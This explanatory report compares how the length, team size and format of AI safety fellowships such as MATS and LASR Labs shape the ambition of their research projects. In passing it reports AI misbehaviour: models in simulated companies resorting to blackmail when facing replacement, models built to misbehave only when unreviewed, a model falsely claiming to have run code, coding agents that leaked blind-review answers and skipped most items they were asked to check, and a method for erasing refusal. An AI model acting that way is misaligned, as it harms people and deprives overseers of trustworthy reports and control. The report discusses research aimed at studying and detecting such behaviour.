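# How the length and format of AI safety research fellowships affect the ambition of their projects

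## What a fellowship term is and how project ambition can be compared

An AI safety research fellowship is a fixed period in which a newcomer to the field does research under someone who already works in it. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes technical work on the systems and work on policy and security. Fellowships are not degrees, and most pay a stipend. MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) gives the usual reason for running them, a shortage of trained people in the field.

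Six of the better-known programmes differ enough in length and format to compare. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) takes fellows full-time in Berkeley and London. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts full-time fellows into small teams. SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) and AI Safety Camp are remote and part-time. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, and the AI company Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program. The question is whether a longer, part-time or team format leads to noticeably different projects from a ten-week full-time term. Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison, so any answer requires a good deal of inference from what the organisers report and what their fellows have produced.

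Participants have varied backgrounds. LASR Labs has taken current undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. SPAR does not require prior research experience, and many of its successful participants had none. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, a machine learning background or published papers, but it wants evidence that an applicant can complete research. SPAR calls its participants mentees and AI Safety Camp calls them team members, but this report calls them all fellows.

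A fellow's job is to learn enough of the field to work on a question, agree on that question with a mentor, do the experiments or analysis, and present the result. The mentor (LASR Labs says "supervisor") is an experienced researcher, often employed at an AI company, a government institute or a nonprofit, who advises on the project and in many cases came up with it. Mentors commit few hours. In its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS promises at least one hour a week, plus messages in between, and SPAR asks its mentors for two to ten hours a week. MATS and Astra also employ research managers, who meet fellows regularly and help when a project stalls.

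### Scope and ambition

People use "ambitious" to describe both a project's scope and its ambition, and a comparison of formats goes wrong if it confuses the two. Scope is how much work a project sets out to do, including the number of questions, experiments, built systems, people and hours. Ambition is how much would be learned if the project succeeded, together with the risk its authors accept that it yields nothing publishable. AI Safety Camp mixes the two in its project proposal template, where it asks under the heading of scope for the most and least ambitious versions of the project.

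Two projects that Anthropic lists from past fellows show the difference. In one, fellows put 16 leading AI models into simulated companies where the models could send emails and see sensitive information, then had them face replacement or a conflict of goals. Models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. The project was large in scope, but it carried fairly little risk for the fellows, because testing 16 models would give them a paper whether or not the models behaved well.

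In the other project, fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student came out preferring owls too. The core test was small in scope, with one trait, one set of numbers and one round of training. It was also risky, because the effect seemed unlikely beforehand and there would have been little reason to publish a null result. Its success taught a lot, since the effect extended to misaligned behaviour and survived rigorous filtering of the data, though it appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model.

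This pair gives a rough test for the risk half of ambition: whether a negative result would have been worth publishing. Its weakness is that outsiders mostly apply it to projects that worked, since a fellow who took a risk on an odd idea and failed may leave behind only a poster. Lists of a programme's outputs therefore understate how much risk its fellows took, by an unknown amount.

### The six formats in late 2026

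MATS varies in length by term. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists a ten-week term, from 28 September to 4 December, while the winter 2027 term lasts twelve weeks. Astra's exact dates, 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, come from Granted AI, a grants aggregator that copies the official page. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists the same months. The table shows the SPAR and AI Safety Camp rounds that ran in the first half of 2026.

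| Programme | Weeks | Hours per week | Fellows per project | Extension | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 (autumn 2026), 12 (winter 2027) | 40 | Usually 1 | 6 or 12 months, by selection | Research plan midway, presentation at a closing symposium |
| LASR Labs | 13 | Full-time | 3–4 | None advertised | One paper, submitted or posted as a preprint |
| SPAR | 13 | 5–20 | 3–4 on average | Optional continuation | Demo Day presentation, often a paper later |
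| AI Safety Camp | 14 | 10 | 3–5, including the lead | Informal, if the team wishes | Final presentation, plus whatever the team proposed |
| Anthropic Fellows | About 17 | 40 | Not fixed, often 2 or more | Possible | A public output such as a paper |
| Constellation's Astra | 21 | Full-time | Not fixed | None advertised for this round | No set form |

SPAR's average team size comes from spring 2025, when SPAR counted more than 160 researchers on more than 45 projects. Anthropic publishes no team size, but its call for the 2026 cohorts names at least two fellows for each past project it lists. The term is the main period that everyone gets, and an extension is further time after it. Astra's entry for extensions applies only to the current round, because Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* shows a separate three-month extension for the cohort that began in January 2026. At MATS the extension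 comes with a stipend, housing and money for computing, whereas an AI Safety Camp team that keeps going does so by its own choice after the camp has officially ended.

### Person-hours

Person-hours are the simplest measure of how much work a format allows. They equal hours per week times weeks times people on the project. A MATS fellow has 400 person-hours in a ten-week term and 480 in a twelve-week one. If full-time means 40 hours a week, a LASR Labs fellow has 520, and a team has 1,560 with three members or 2,080 with four. Four months at Anthropic come to about 680 per fellow. Astra's 21 weeks come to 840, minus any time a fellow takes off over Christmas.

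Part-time programmes give each fellow relatively few hours, but a team's combined hours can exceed those of one full-time fellow. A SPAR fellow has between 65 and 260 hours. But SPAR put the combined effort on a single project at 5 to 100 hours a week, which comes to as much as 1,300 hours over 13 weeks. An AI Safety Camp member working the expected 10 hours a week has 140 hours over the 14 weeks. A team of four has 560, more than a MATS fellow gets from a twelve-week full-time term.

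Ranking fellowships by length gives a quite different order from ranking them by the labour available to each project. Astra's term is eight weeks longer than LASR Labs', but the smallest LASR team has nearly twice as many hours as an Astra fellow working alone. Team size is therefore a better first guide than term length to how large a project is likely to be.

Hours from several people are not always as useful as the same number from one person. LASR Labs advertises the rigour that a full-time team of three or four makes possible, and that seems plausible for work that can be divided, such as testing more models, running more baselines, or having a second person check the code. It is much less plausible for a question that one person has to puzzle over for two months before writing anything down. Each team member also has to learn the field separately, so a team of four spends four times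 as many hours on that as one person would.

### How much of a term is research

Learning costs matter because they do not shrink much when the term does. Call the time spent learning the field, the tools and the question "onboarding". Then:

research time = term − onboarding − write-up

Suppose onboarding takes three full-time weeks and writing up takes two. A 10-week term then leaves 5 weeks for research and a 17-week term leaves 12, so a term that is 70% longer gives 140% more research time. Under the same assumptions, MATS's variation from 10 weeks to 12 lengthens the term by 20% and the research time by 40%.

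The three weeks for onboarding and the other two weeks of overhead are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. With two weeks of total overhead instead of five, the 17-week term has 88% more research time than the 10-week term. With seven weeks, it has 233% more. LASR Labs sets aside one week for studying and criticising project proposals before teams form. MATS fellows usually settle the project with their mentor in the early weeks, according to *Applying to MATS*, and hand in a research plan about halfway through, though many will have started experiments before then. Three weeks of onboarding falls within the range suggested by this limited evidence. A fellow who already knows the field might need less than one week.

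Teams still have an advantage in total research time under the model. After the same deductions, each member of a three-person LASR Labs team has 8 research weeks, which gives the team 24 person-weeks, compared with 16 for an Astra fellow working alone.

Under the model, a part-time fellow who works 10 hours a week for 13 weeks does not have enough time even for onboarding and writing up. Onboarding takes 120 hours (three full-time weeks) and writing up takes 80, but the fellow has only 130 hours in total. Yet SPAR, a part-time programme, reports that most of its projects lead to papers, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong in such cases. Fellows may already know the subject, the mentor may arrive with the question fully worked out, a team may split the reading, or work may continue after the official end. Some of these would make the project smaller, and others would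 only move hours outside the programme's dates.

A term limits rounds of feedback as well as hours of work. With one meeting a week, a ten-week MATS term has about ten rounds of mentor feedback and Astra has about twenty-one. An AI Safety Camp team, which meets weekly, has fourteen. The part-time team therefore gets more rounds than the ten-week full-time fellow, but each person does a quarter as much work between them. That may suit a project that involves a lot of waiting for survey responses or a slow training run, but it suits debugging rather badly.

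Longer terms should make it less risky to try an uncertain idea, because a fellow has more time to recover if it fails. A fellow who finds after 3 weeks that an idea is wrong has only 2 weeks to find another if the term allows 5 research weeks, but 9 if it allows 12, which is enough to start again. Longer terms don't necessarily make projects more ambitious, though, because a fellow can spend the extra weeks adding models and experiments to a safe project, which increases its scope but not its ambition.

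*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an essay by an independent alignment researcher who interviewed participants in early editions, argues that short terms call for easier projects, and that a fixed, fairly short term also calls for projects with less variable outcomes. The need for predictable outcomes discourages conceptual work, where people flail about for an unpredictable time, and favours work that looks like engineering. The participants acknowledged that the camp was short, but also that they "weren't maximally ambitious anyhow" and mainly wanted to make something they could be proud of. These were informal interviews with a sample of people from one programme, but they suggest that projects may be modest partly because of what fellows wanted to do, and not only because of the length of the term.

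Extensions can also make the length of the term a poor guide to how much time a fellow is planning for. In recent cohorts, MATS has accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for one. A fellow who expects another six months can reasonably put off the write-up and start a project that will not fit into ten weeks.

### What else differs between programmes

Even a clear difference in projects would not show that length or team size caused it, because the programmes differ in nearly everything else.

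Fellowships select different people. Constellation puts applicants to Astra's empirical stream through a coding test, work tests and an interview. At AI Safety Camp, project leads pick their own teams, and leads of research projects must have research experience. If Astra's projects turn out more ambitious than SPAR's, the reason may be that Astra's fellows were more advanced when they started.

A project's ambition also depends, probably a lot, on who proposes it. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas and fellows choose among them, and Astra's host organisations do much the same. MATS fellows develop a direction with their mentor. At AI Safety Camp the lead brings the idea, and the organisers suggest that leads with very ambitious projects pick a smaller sub-goal for the camp. A senior researcher's idea may be riskier than a newcomer would dare to propose, or it may be a well-defined piece of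 the mentor's existing agenda. In both cases the mentor sets the ambition, and the length of the fellow's term has little to do with it.

Fields differ in what a few months can yield. Anthropic's safety fellows do empirical work, while the AI Safety Camp project list for 2026 includes tests of classifiers that monitor AI models, a simulated market in permits for computing power, and a new YouTube channel. The ambition of a YouTube channel can't sensibly be compared with that of an interpretability paper, so comparisons have to stay within a field, which leaves few projects in each group being compared.

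Fellowships also differ in their computing budgets. Astra offers up to $15,000 a month per fellow and Anthropic about the same, which comes to roughly $75,000 and $60,000 over a full term. AI Safety Camp budgets up to $1,000 per project for its next edition, including tools. Even with unlimited time, a camp team could be unable to train what an Anthropic fellow trains in a week. A longer term doesn't always come with a larger budget. MATS gave $12,000 for the twelve weeks of summer 2026, then $8,000 a month in autumn, or about $18,000 for ten weeks.

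The lag before papers appear also complicates comparisons. In its call for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. In its call for January 2027, it reported that over 65% of more than 200 fellows had published work. The later figure is probably lower because many recent fellows have not had time to publish, though the later call counts "published work" rather than papers, and a programme that grows quickly may change in other ways. The lag makes any older cohort look more productive relative to a newer one, whatever the length of their terms.

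## MATS: ten to twelve full-time weeks with an optional extension

MATS is the obvious baseline because it has run full-time terms of ten to twelve weeks for several years, usually with one fellow per project. It is slightly misleading as a baseline, though, because about three-quarters of its fellows stay on for an extension that now lasts at least six months. For most fellows, the term is therefore the start of a project that takes most of a year.

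### Term lengths since 2024

The standard MATS term used to be ten weeks. MATS ran ten-week terms in summer 2024 and, according to its *Program Overview*, from 6 January to 14 March 2025. The January to March 2026 and summer 2026 cohorts each had twelve weeks. For the summer cohort, MATS planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest intake so far. The autumn 2026 term went back to ten weeks, and the winter 2027 term will have twelve.

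MATS does not seem to have explained these changes. It comes closest in its call for the autumn cohort, which it describes as its first in autumn and part of a shift to three fellowships a year that should let it train more people. The autumn term is probably two weeks shorter because it has to fit between a summer term that ends in August and a winter term that starts in January. Autumn fellows get the same milestones and extension as everyone else, which suggests that MATS does not want smaller projects from them.

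MATS's computing budgets have changed far more than the length of its program. A fellow in early 2026 had about $1,000 a week to rent processors and pay for calls to commercial models. For winter 2027, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month, or about $3,700 a week, in its technical tracks. One early 2026 fellow thought an intermediate increase, to about $2,000 a week, was meant to encourage more ambitious projects. If that's right, MATS has tried to raise ambition more by increasing computing budgets than by lengthening the program.

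It is too early to judge whether the autumn fellows' projects are smaller than the summer fellows'. The autumn term ends in December 2026, and two of the projects traced below led to public papers roughly three and eight months after their terms ended. Even in late 2027 the comparison will be confounded, because the autumn cohort also has two new tracks (biosecurity, and founding new organisations) and a larger computing budget.

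### What happens during a term

A term starts with scoping, which works differently in each stream, MATS's word for a group of projects under one or more mentors with a shared agenda. MATS says that in the autumn 2026 Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at an opening session, fellows get about a week to try some of them, and each fellow has a project from week 2. Other mentors assign the direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. One biosecurity mentor lets a fellow explore several projects in the first week before choosing. The Alignment Research Center, a small group that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, expects most of its fellows to work on more than one project.

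A one-week trial can show that the code runs and that there are early signs of an effect, but it reveals little about an idea that needs a month of thought before there is anything to measure. Quick scoping therefore probably favours projects that give early results, but it leaves eight or more weeks of a ten-week term for the work itself.

At least one stream takes much longer to choose projects. Team Shard, mentored by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, had its early 2026 fellows spend about five of the twelve weeks running small tests and looking for a project that excited them. One of those fellows thought most other teams took zero to two weeks. Five weeks of searching would take up half of a ten-week term, so losing two weeks matters more to a stream like this than to one that settles its projects in week 2.

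The next milestone is the research plan, which fellows in winter 2024–25 wrote about a month into the term. It set out a threat model (how AI might cause the harm in question), a theory of change (how the research would make that less likely) and a list of deliverables. Fellows now usually submit the plan around the midpoint, in week 5 or 6. The list of deliverables probably limits scope most, because fellows have to name things that look feasible in the time left.

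But the plan also counts towards the extension. In its January 2026 post for applicants, MATS explains that it decides on extensions based on mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of the term's milestones. Fellows presumably want to show credible progress while leaving enough work to justify another six months. The midpoint therefore limits projects less strictly than it would in a programme that ended in week 10.

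The term closes with a symposium, where fellows present posters to people from the AI safety field. They need something to show, but not a finished paper. A fellow can present an effect found in one model and leave testing for it in ten others until later. A fellow whose idea failed can present the failure, so a risky project should be safer to attempt at MATS than at LASR Labs, which expects every team to produce a paper. But extension reviewers judge the poster too, and a failed idea may not impress them.

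### The extension

The extension lasts six or twelve months and begins about two weeks after the term ends. According to the January 2026 post, about 75% of all fellows continue. MATS gives an 80% acceptance rate for extension applicants in recent cohorts. If that rate covers the same people, about 94% of fellows apply. In the autumn announcement, MATS gives "over 80%" as the share of fellows, not applicants, who receive an extension, though that may just be loose wording.

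MATS estimates that about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme is in the extension. A six-month extension brings a ten-week term to about 36 weeks and a twelve-week term to about 38, so the 20% difference between the terms shrinks to less than 6%. At 40 hours a week, 36 weeks is 1,440 hours, compared with 840 for an Astra fellow. MATS is therefore the shorter programme only for the quarter of its fellows who leave at the end of the term.

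The most detailed evidence on how fellows use an extension comes from the four-month one that ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Fifty fellows applied and MATS accepted 36. Each needed a mentor's endorsement, a research plan that satisfied a group of alumni and contractors, and independent funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. About 16 fellows worked from an office in London, 4 in Berkeley and the other 16 remotely. MATS surveyed 16 people at the end, then surveyed or interviewed 18 about five months later. Each group was at most half the cohort, and fellows with results to report may have been more willing to reply.

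About 75% had published their results, whether as a paper, a blog post or a codebase. MATS reported the share with peer-reviewed work inconsistently, as 57% of the whole cohort and as 57% of those who had published, which would be about 43% of the cohort. Either rate is high for projects less than a year old.

Almost all the fellows applied for the extension to continue the research they had started. They felt they had only begun to build momentum in the ten weeks and were "far from having strong results for publication". Many said the extension is often the only time when fellows produce work that outsiders can evaluate. They described the term as a time for exploring ideas and learning how people in the field talk, and the extension as a time for finishing experiments and writing papers. Nobody dropped out. About a third of the fellows said their output had fallen below their own goals,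 a third said it had met them, and a third said it had exceeded them.

During the extension, fellows mostly lacked contact and structure. They met their mentors less often than during the term, some felt isolated, and several wanted soft deadlines and projects planned around conference dates. Research managers partly made up for this, and fellows found them more useful than they had during the term. MATS also missed some chances to connect people. One group of fellows set out to extend a former fellow's research without knowing that person, and MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

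A month of extension has fewer seminars and events than a month of term, which leaves more uninterrupted hours for research, but it also has fewer rounds of feedback. This suits a fellow who already knows which experiments to run better than one whose idea has just failed, because a mentor's attention is most useful at that point.

### Three projects and their dates

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied why chat models refuse harmful requests. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern in those numbers. In each of 13 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, the researchers found a single direction that controlled refusal. Erasing it made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

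The core test needed only one model, so its scope was small, and the researchers could extend it to others. It also carried some risk, because if refusal had depended on many patterns tangled together, the result would have been harder to describe and probably harder to publish.

Arditi and colleagues credit the work to the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, in the stream of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. They may have run earlier experiments, so the project may not have gone from nothing to a result in ten weeks. They wrote it up after the term. They posted a preview on 27 April 2024, almost four weeks after the extension began. The submission deadline for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, was 22 May. They made the full paper public on 17 June and revised it until 30 October. Both a workshop at ICML, another large conference, and the main track of NeurIPS accepted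 the paper.

A project from the following year was done during the extension itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal numbers before and after training on a narrow topic, and found that the difference reveals the topic. For instance, after training a model on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, the researchers could read the word "cat" from the difference. This matters because researchers often test their safety methods on such narrowly trained models, which may be unrealistically easy to interpret.

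Minder and colleagues credit the extension of the seventh MATS cohort but don't mention the cohort's main term, which almost certainly ended on 14 March 2025. Their post appeared 25 weeks later, on 5 September, and the ICLR conference accepted a fuller paper for 2026. It is unclear whether the question first came up during the main term, so the project shows only that substantial research happens in extensions, not that fellows start new projects in them.

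The 2026 example can be followed more closely. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for a way to detect bad behaviour that a model shows only in unusual situations. An auditor who tests a model before release can easily miss such behaviour by not thinking of the right prompt. Their method is to train the model briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, while allowing only a random fraction of its trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up under this restriction more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this as a ratio:

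recovered elicitability = behaviour score after training a fraction of the parameters ÷ score after training all of them

They first built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody was reviewing their answers, along with five matching models that never did. The new method could tell the two groups apart, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do. It then separated seven models built by other researchers from the ordinary model they were based on. It also worked on behaviour that nobody had deliberately put there. With 5% of the parameters free to change, a Qwen model scored 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and 0.00 for two behaviours it wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

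The project very probably began at MATS. Kane and colleagues thank other fellows in the ninth cohort, which ran from January to March 2026, for discussing the early experiments. The fellows belonged to Team Shard, so about five weeks of exploration preceded the project. They submitted a version to NeurIPS around May, and the paper is dated November 2026.

Some of the experiments can be dated by the research they rely on. The one on emotional distress in Google's Gemma model uses a finding published in March, and the one on Qwen uses a search published in July. The fellows may have seen either before publication, but the basic idea and the purpose-built models seem to date from the term or soon after, and the tests on ordinary models seem to have come mostly in the extension. The two fellows also divided the experiments, which is easy once the method exists. Jiao took the seven models from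 outside and Kane took the rest.

Kane and colleagues still call their work a proof of concept. They haven't compared the method with others under realistic auditing conditions. They also don't know how often it raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, which an auditor would need to know before deciding whether to use it. The extra months seem to have gone into showing the effect in more models, which increased the project's scope more than its ambition.

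This example is not typical of MATS in how much time the mentors give. Turner and Cloud, the two mentors, say in *Team Shard* that they each meet every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, in addition to a team meeting, and they claim the highest mentor investment of any stream. A fellow who gets half an hour a week from a remote mentor might not find a good project in five weeks of exploration.

### Larger questions or finished papers

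Judging by the 2024 survey, fellows seem to use the extension mainly to turn a term's results into papers, rather than to attempt larger questions. They applied to finish what they had started, and mostly came away with completed experiments and papers. MATS similarly says that fellows in the Anthropic stream frequently receive further funding and mentorship "to complete their research project", and that this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. The refusal project also fits this pattern, since its preview was out in the first month.

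There is some evidence for the more ambitious use. Sara Price, a fellow in the 2024 extension, valued it for giving "more time to explore independently" and for the chance to collaborate outside her stream. The Minder project may be an example. Extensions of six to twelve months also leave much more time for a second question than the four months Price and the others had, but there seems to be no comparable survey of them.

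The prospect of an extension can also affect which project a fellow starts, and this effect has probably grown. In 2024, a fellow choosing a project in week 2 knew that staying on would require outside funding, and MATS turned down 28% of extension applicants. Now MATS provides the funding and turns down only about a fifth. This should lead fellows to choose more ambitious projects at the start of the term, but outsiders can't easily check because published papers rarely mention the other projects their authors considered.

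In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a separate Residency for "foundational questions that take years, not weeks, to pay off", including a track for two-year staff researchers. The organisers presumably saw a gap that the fellowship and its extension don't fill.

Fellows also use the extension to look for work, and MATS is happy for them to leave early if they find a job. The early 2026 fellow mentioned above advised others to put off job applications until the extension, saying that applying takes at least a day a week. At that rate, a six-month extension leaves about 21 weeks for research instead of 26. Fellows do need time to find work, since three of the 18 who answered the later 2024 survey still had no job five months after the extension.

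### Working hours, dead ends and coding agents

Fellows' working hours vary by more than the difference between a ten-week and a twelve-week term. The same fellow usually worked from about 8:30 or 9 am until 11 pm or midnight, with breaks, and guessed that most others worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and some more at weekends. Other fellows later disagreed, saying this was longer than average. But even someone who works 60 hours a week for ten weeks puts in 600 hours, compared with 480 for someone who works the official 40 hours a week for twelve. The person-hours in the previous section are therefore best read as minimums for MATS, and they may be too low for other full-time programmes too.

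Many of those hours went to work that produced nothing useful. The team presented its experiments to the mentors every Thursday, and the fellow sometimes learned there that a full day's work could never have succeeded. Dinner conversations also saved the fellow from pursuing two ideas that other people were already working on. A remote fellow might have spent weeks on either.

The computing budget suggests that much of a project never reaches the paper. At $1,000 each per week, two fellows had $24,000 for the term, and this pair asked for $3,000 more. The experiments in the Kane paper used about 541 hours of processor time on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Even at $5 an hour, that would cost about $2,700, a tenth of the total. Some of the rest paid for calls to commercial models, which served in the paper as judges and writers of training data, but a large part probably went on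 exploration and on runs that the fellows later discarded.

AI coding agents, which write and run software from instructions in plain language, are changing how much of this a fellow can do. MATS doesn't seem to have published anything on how these agents affect project size, so the evidence is mainly this one fellow's experience. The fellow had never used a GPU before the term and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do all the coding. By the end, the fellow was running experiments on 32 GPUs for half an hour instead of 2 GPUs for eight hours, which uses the same total GPU time. The first set of experiments in the Kane paper includes 993 training runs, which would take about 12 days on one GPU and about nine hours on 32.

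With coding and computing this fast, supervision became the limit. The fellow could manage two agents working on two different experiments. With four, every experiment had a critical logical flaw, because nobody could keep them all in mind well enough to check them. The agents also did poor science. When asked to set up a blind review, in which the reviewer must not know what a dataset is meant to show, they often put the answer in the file name. When asked to check every item in a dataset, they would often look at fewer than a tenth of them. These were models from early 2026, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

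If this experience is at all typical, agents increase scope much more than ambition. They reduce the time spent learning tools during onboarding and make it easier to add another model or baseline. They help less with choosing a good question or noticing that an experiment can't answer it, which is what Team Shard's five weeks were for. Fellows can probably do much more experimental work in ten weeks in autumn 2026 than they could in early 2024, so a larger project from a recent cohort is weak evidence that a longer term or extension made the difference.

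## LASR Labs: one paper by a team in thirteen weeks

LASR Labs puts three or four full-time fellows on one project and expects them to submit a paper by the end of a 13-week term. The term is one to three weeks longer than the one at MATS, but LASR advertises no extension, so a team has about three months for work that most MATS fellows spread over eight or nine months. However, even a team of three has over three times the person-hours of one MATS fellow in a twelve-week term.

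Fellows work in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office they share with researchers from several AI safety organisations. Each team has a mentor, often from Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute or a university. LASR's staff run workshops and check on progress. In its call for the summer 2024 round, LASR Labs made all of this support optional "except accountability". That round lasted 12 weeks, with teams of four, and the format has hardly changed since.

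### Choosing among ready-made projects

LASR recruits mentors and their projects before the fellows arrive. In the opening week, called week 0, fellows study and criticise the proposals and learn how each is supposed to reduce the risk from advanced AI. They then say which projects they prefer, and LASR matches them into teams. In 2023 every fellow got one of their top-rated projects.

In 2024 the fellows assessed about 12 proposals and the cohort produced five papers, so more than half the proposals probably never got a team. This gave fellows a real say in what LASR worked on. They may have less say now, because recent calls offer only "a handful" of proposals and LASR Labs named six mentors for the winter 2026 round. If each mentor brings one project, most proposals will get a team, and the fellows will mainly decide who works on which. The mentors also determine the subjects. *LASR Labs*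 (Riggs, Robertson and LASR Labs, 2025) reports that most of the summer 2025 projects were about monitoring and controlling AI systems, so a fellow with other interests had few options.

This is much faster than scoping a project alone. Team Shard's fellows at MATS ran small tests for about five weeks before they settled on a question, and a LASR team of four that did the same would use 20 person-weeks. LASR fellows have one week and presumably judge the proposals mostly on paper. But they find out later whether the idea works, and they get little practice in coming up with a question. They do get practice in comparing questions. LASR Labs now describes choosing between them as often the most important research decision, since two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter.

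Matching by preference may also filter out strange ideas. A MATS project can start with one enthusiastic fellow and a willing mentor, while a LASR project needs three or four people who want it, or at least don't mind it. Risky proposals probably divide opinion more than safe ones, so a project that one fellow loves and the rest think is hopeless may not get a team. LASR doesn't seem to publish the proposals that fellows passed over, so outsiders can't check this.

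### What a team can do that one person can't

A team's main advantage is that it can try several things at once. Suppose a project could go in four directions, each with a 30% chance of working, and testing each one takes a person two weeks. A team of four can test them all in two weeks, with a 76% chance that at least one works. A fellow working alone has the same overall chance but may need eight weeks to test them all, which is about all the research time in a 13-week term under the assumptions in the first section. The team would have six weeks left to build on whatever worked.

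In practice the advantage is smaller, because all four directions address one question from one mentor and will often fail together. If the effect the project was meant to study doesn't exist, all four fellows are stuck.

Teams can also divide the work by type, so that fellows can stick to what they are good at. One can write the code that the others use, another can work out what the theory predicts, and a third can start on the paper while experiments are still running. They can also check each other's code.

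On the other hand, fellows in a team have to keep each other informed. LASR doesn't seem to have published anything about how much time this takes, but it's possible to do a rough calculation. If each fellow spends *h* hours a week on each teammate, in meetings or reading their code, a team of *n* people working 40-hour weeks has this many hours left:

research hours per week = n × (40 − h × (n − 1))

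If each fellow spends two hours a week coordinating with each teammate, a team of four has 136 hours a week left for research instead of 160, a loss of 15%. Adding a fourth person to a team of three still increases the total unless coordination takes more than about 6.7 hours per teammate, which would be half of each fellow's week. So meetings alone are unlikely to cancel out the benefit of a larger team.

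Waiting is probably a bigger problem, because nobody can measure how common an effect is until someone has worked out exactly what it is, and adding people doesn't speed that up much. The calculation also leaves out disagreements about what to do next, which a fellow working alone doesn't have.

There is little direct evidence from fellows. In its call for the spring 2025 round, LASR Labs quotes one saying that working in a team "allows for faster progress on our research". But LASR picked the quote to attract applicants, and the fellow probably had no similar solo project to compare with the team's.

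AI coding agents now let one fellow run several experiments at once, but the early 2026 MATS fellow could keep track of only two agents working on different experiments. If that limit is typical, a team of four could supervise about eight agents and would keep its advantage over a single fellow.

### The pull towards safe questions

LASR is aimed at people who want a job in AI safety within a year, and offers them "a published result and evidence that you can do research". A fellow with that goal has good reason to prefer a question that is sure to produce a paper. Being in a team probably strengthens that preference, because anyone who argues for a long shot also risks two or three teammates' chances of publishing. The organisers seem to select for feasible projects too. Two of the three fellows quoted in the spring 2025 call praised the projects as "well-scoped", which suggests that someone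 had already considered what a team could finish.

LASR's requirement that each team write a paper doesn't strictly rule out risky projects, because a preprint is enough. A preprint doesn't have to get past reviewers, so a team whose idea failed can write up the failure, though this would do less for the fellows' careers than a conference paper.

A team can also spread its risk. Two fellows can compare existing methods, which will give them something to report whatever they find, while the other two try an idea that may well fail. A fellow working alone would have to split their time to do both. So it's not obvious whether a team that must write a paper should take more or less risk than a single fellow who only has to present a poster.

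### Publication record

LASR Labs gives complete figures for 2023 and 2024, but later figures are patchy.

| Cohort | Papers or groups | Reported acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 groups | 4 groups, at NeurIPS workshops or the ICLR conference |
| Summer 2024 | 5 papers | 5, all at NeurIPS workshops |
| Spring 2025 | Not stated | 50% of papers, at NeurIPS |
| Summer 2025 and winter 2026 | Not stated | No figures by cohort |

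LASR's other claims give a rough idea of the size of the spring 2025 cohort. LASR says that its fellows had three papers in the main conference at NeurIPS 2025, including one that the organisers chose for a talk. That paper appears to be from a summer 2024 project, described below, so at most two came from spring 2025. If those two are the 50%, the cohort wrote four papers. If LASR also counted NeurIPS workshop papers, the cohort could have written more. LASR also mentions a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop, but doesn't say which cohort won it.

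The move from workshops to the main conference may be due partly to when the terms ended, and not only to better research. The summer 2024 term ended in late September, four months after the main NeurIPS deadline. The spring 2025 term ended on 9 May, and the previous year's deadline had been 22 May. A spring team could therefore aim for the main conference as soon as it finished, while a summer team that wanted to be at NeurIPS that year had to submit to a workshop.

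Workshop acceptance mainly shows that a team finished something a few reviewers found sound and interesting. It is weak evidence of how much anyone learned from the work. It does hint at how risky the projects were, because nine of the ten groups from 2023 and 2024 had papers accepted. If each project had had a one-in-three chance of producing nothing publishable, a record that good would have had only about a 10% chance of occurring. The real risk was therefore probably lower, though some teams may have started with a risky idea and switched to a safer one when it failed.

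### A project on spelling

One of the five papers from summer 2024 can be followed from the first week of term to the main conference. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested a popular tool for finding out what a language model is representing internally. The tool is a sparse autoencoder, which takes a list of numbers *a* from inside the model and computes:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

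â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry in *f* is called a latent, and training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* so that â is close to *a* while few latents are above zero at once. Researchers hope that each latent will then correspond to something a person can understand, such as "this text is about dogs". For most concepts, it is hard to check whether a latent is above zero exactly when the concept is present. The team used spelling because it is easy to check which letter a word starts with.

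The fellows used one model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and over 200 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already trained on it. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the same internal numbers from the model as the autoencoders do, and compared it with the autoencoder latent that seemed to track that letter. None of the autoencoders did as well as the probes.

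They then looked into why. One latent was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A different latent, which was active on variants of the word "short", turned out to carry the information about the letter as well. When the fellows switched this latent off, the model became much worse at picking S as the first letter. When they first removed the part of the latent that matched the S probe, switching off the rest had no significant effect. They called this "feature absorption", and measured how often it happened:

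absorption rate = cases of absorption ÷ words the probe classified correctly

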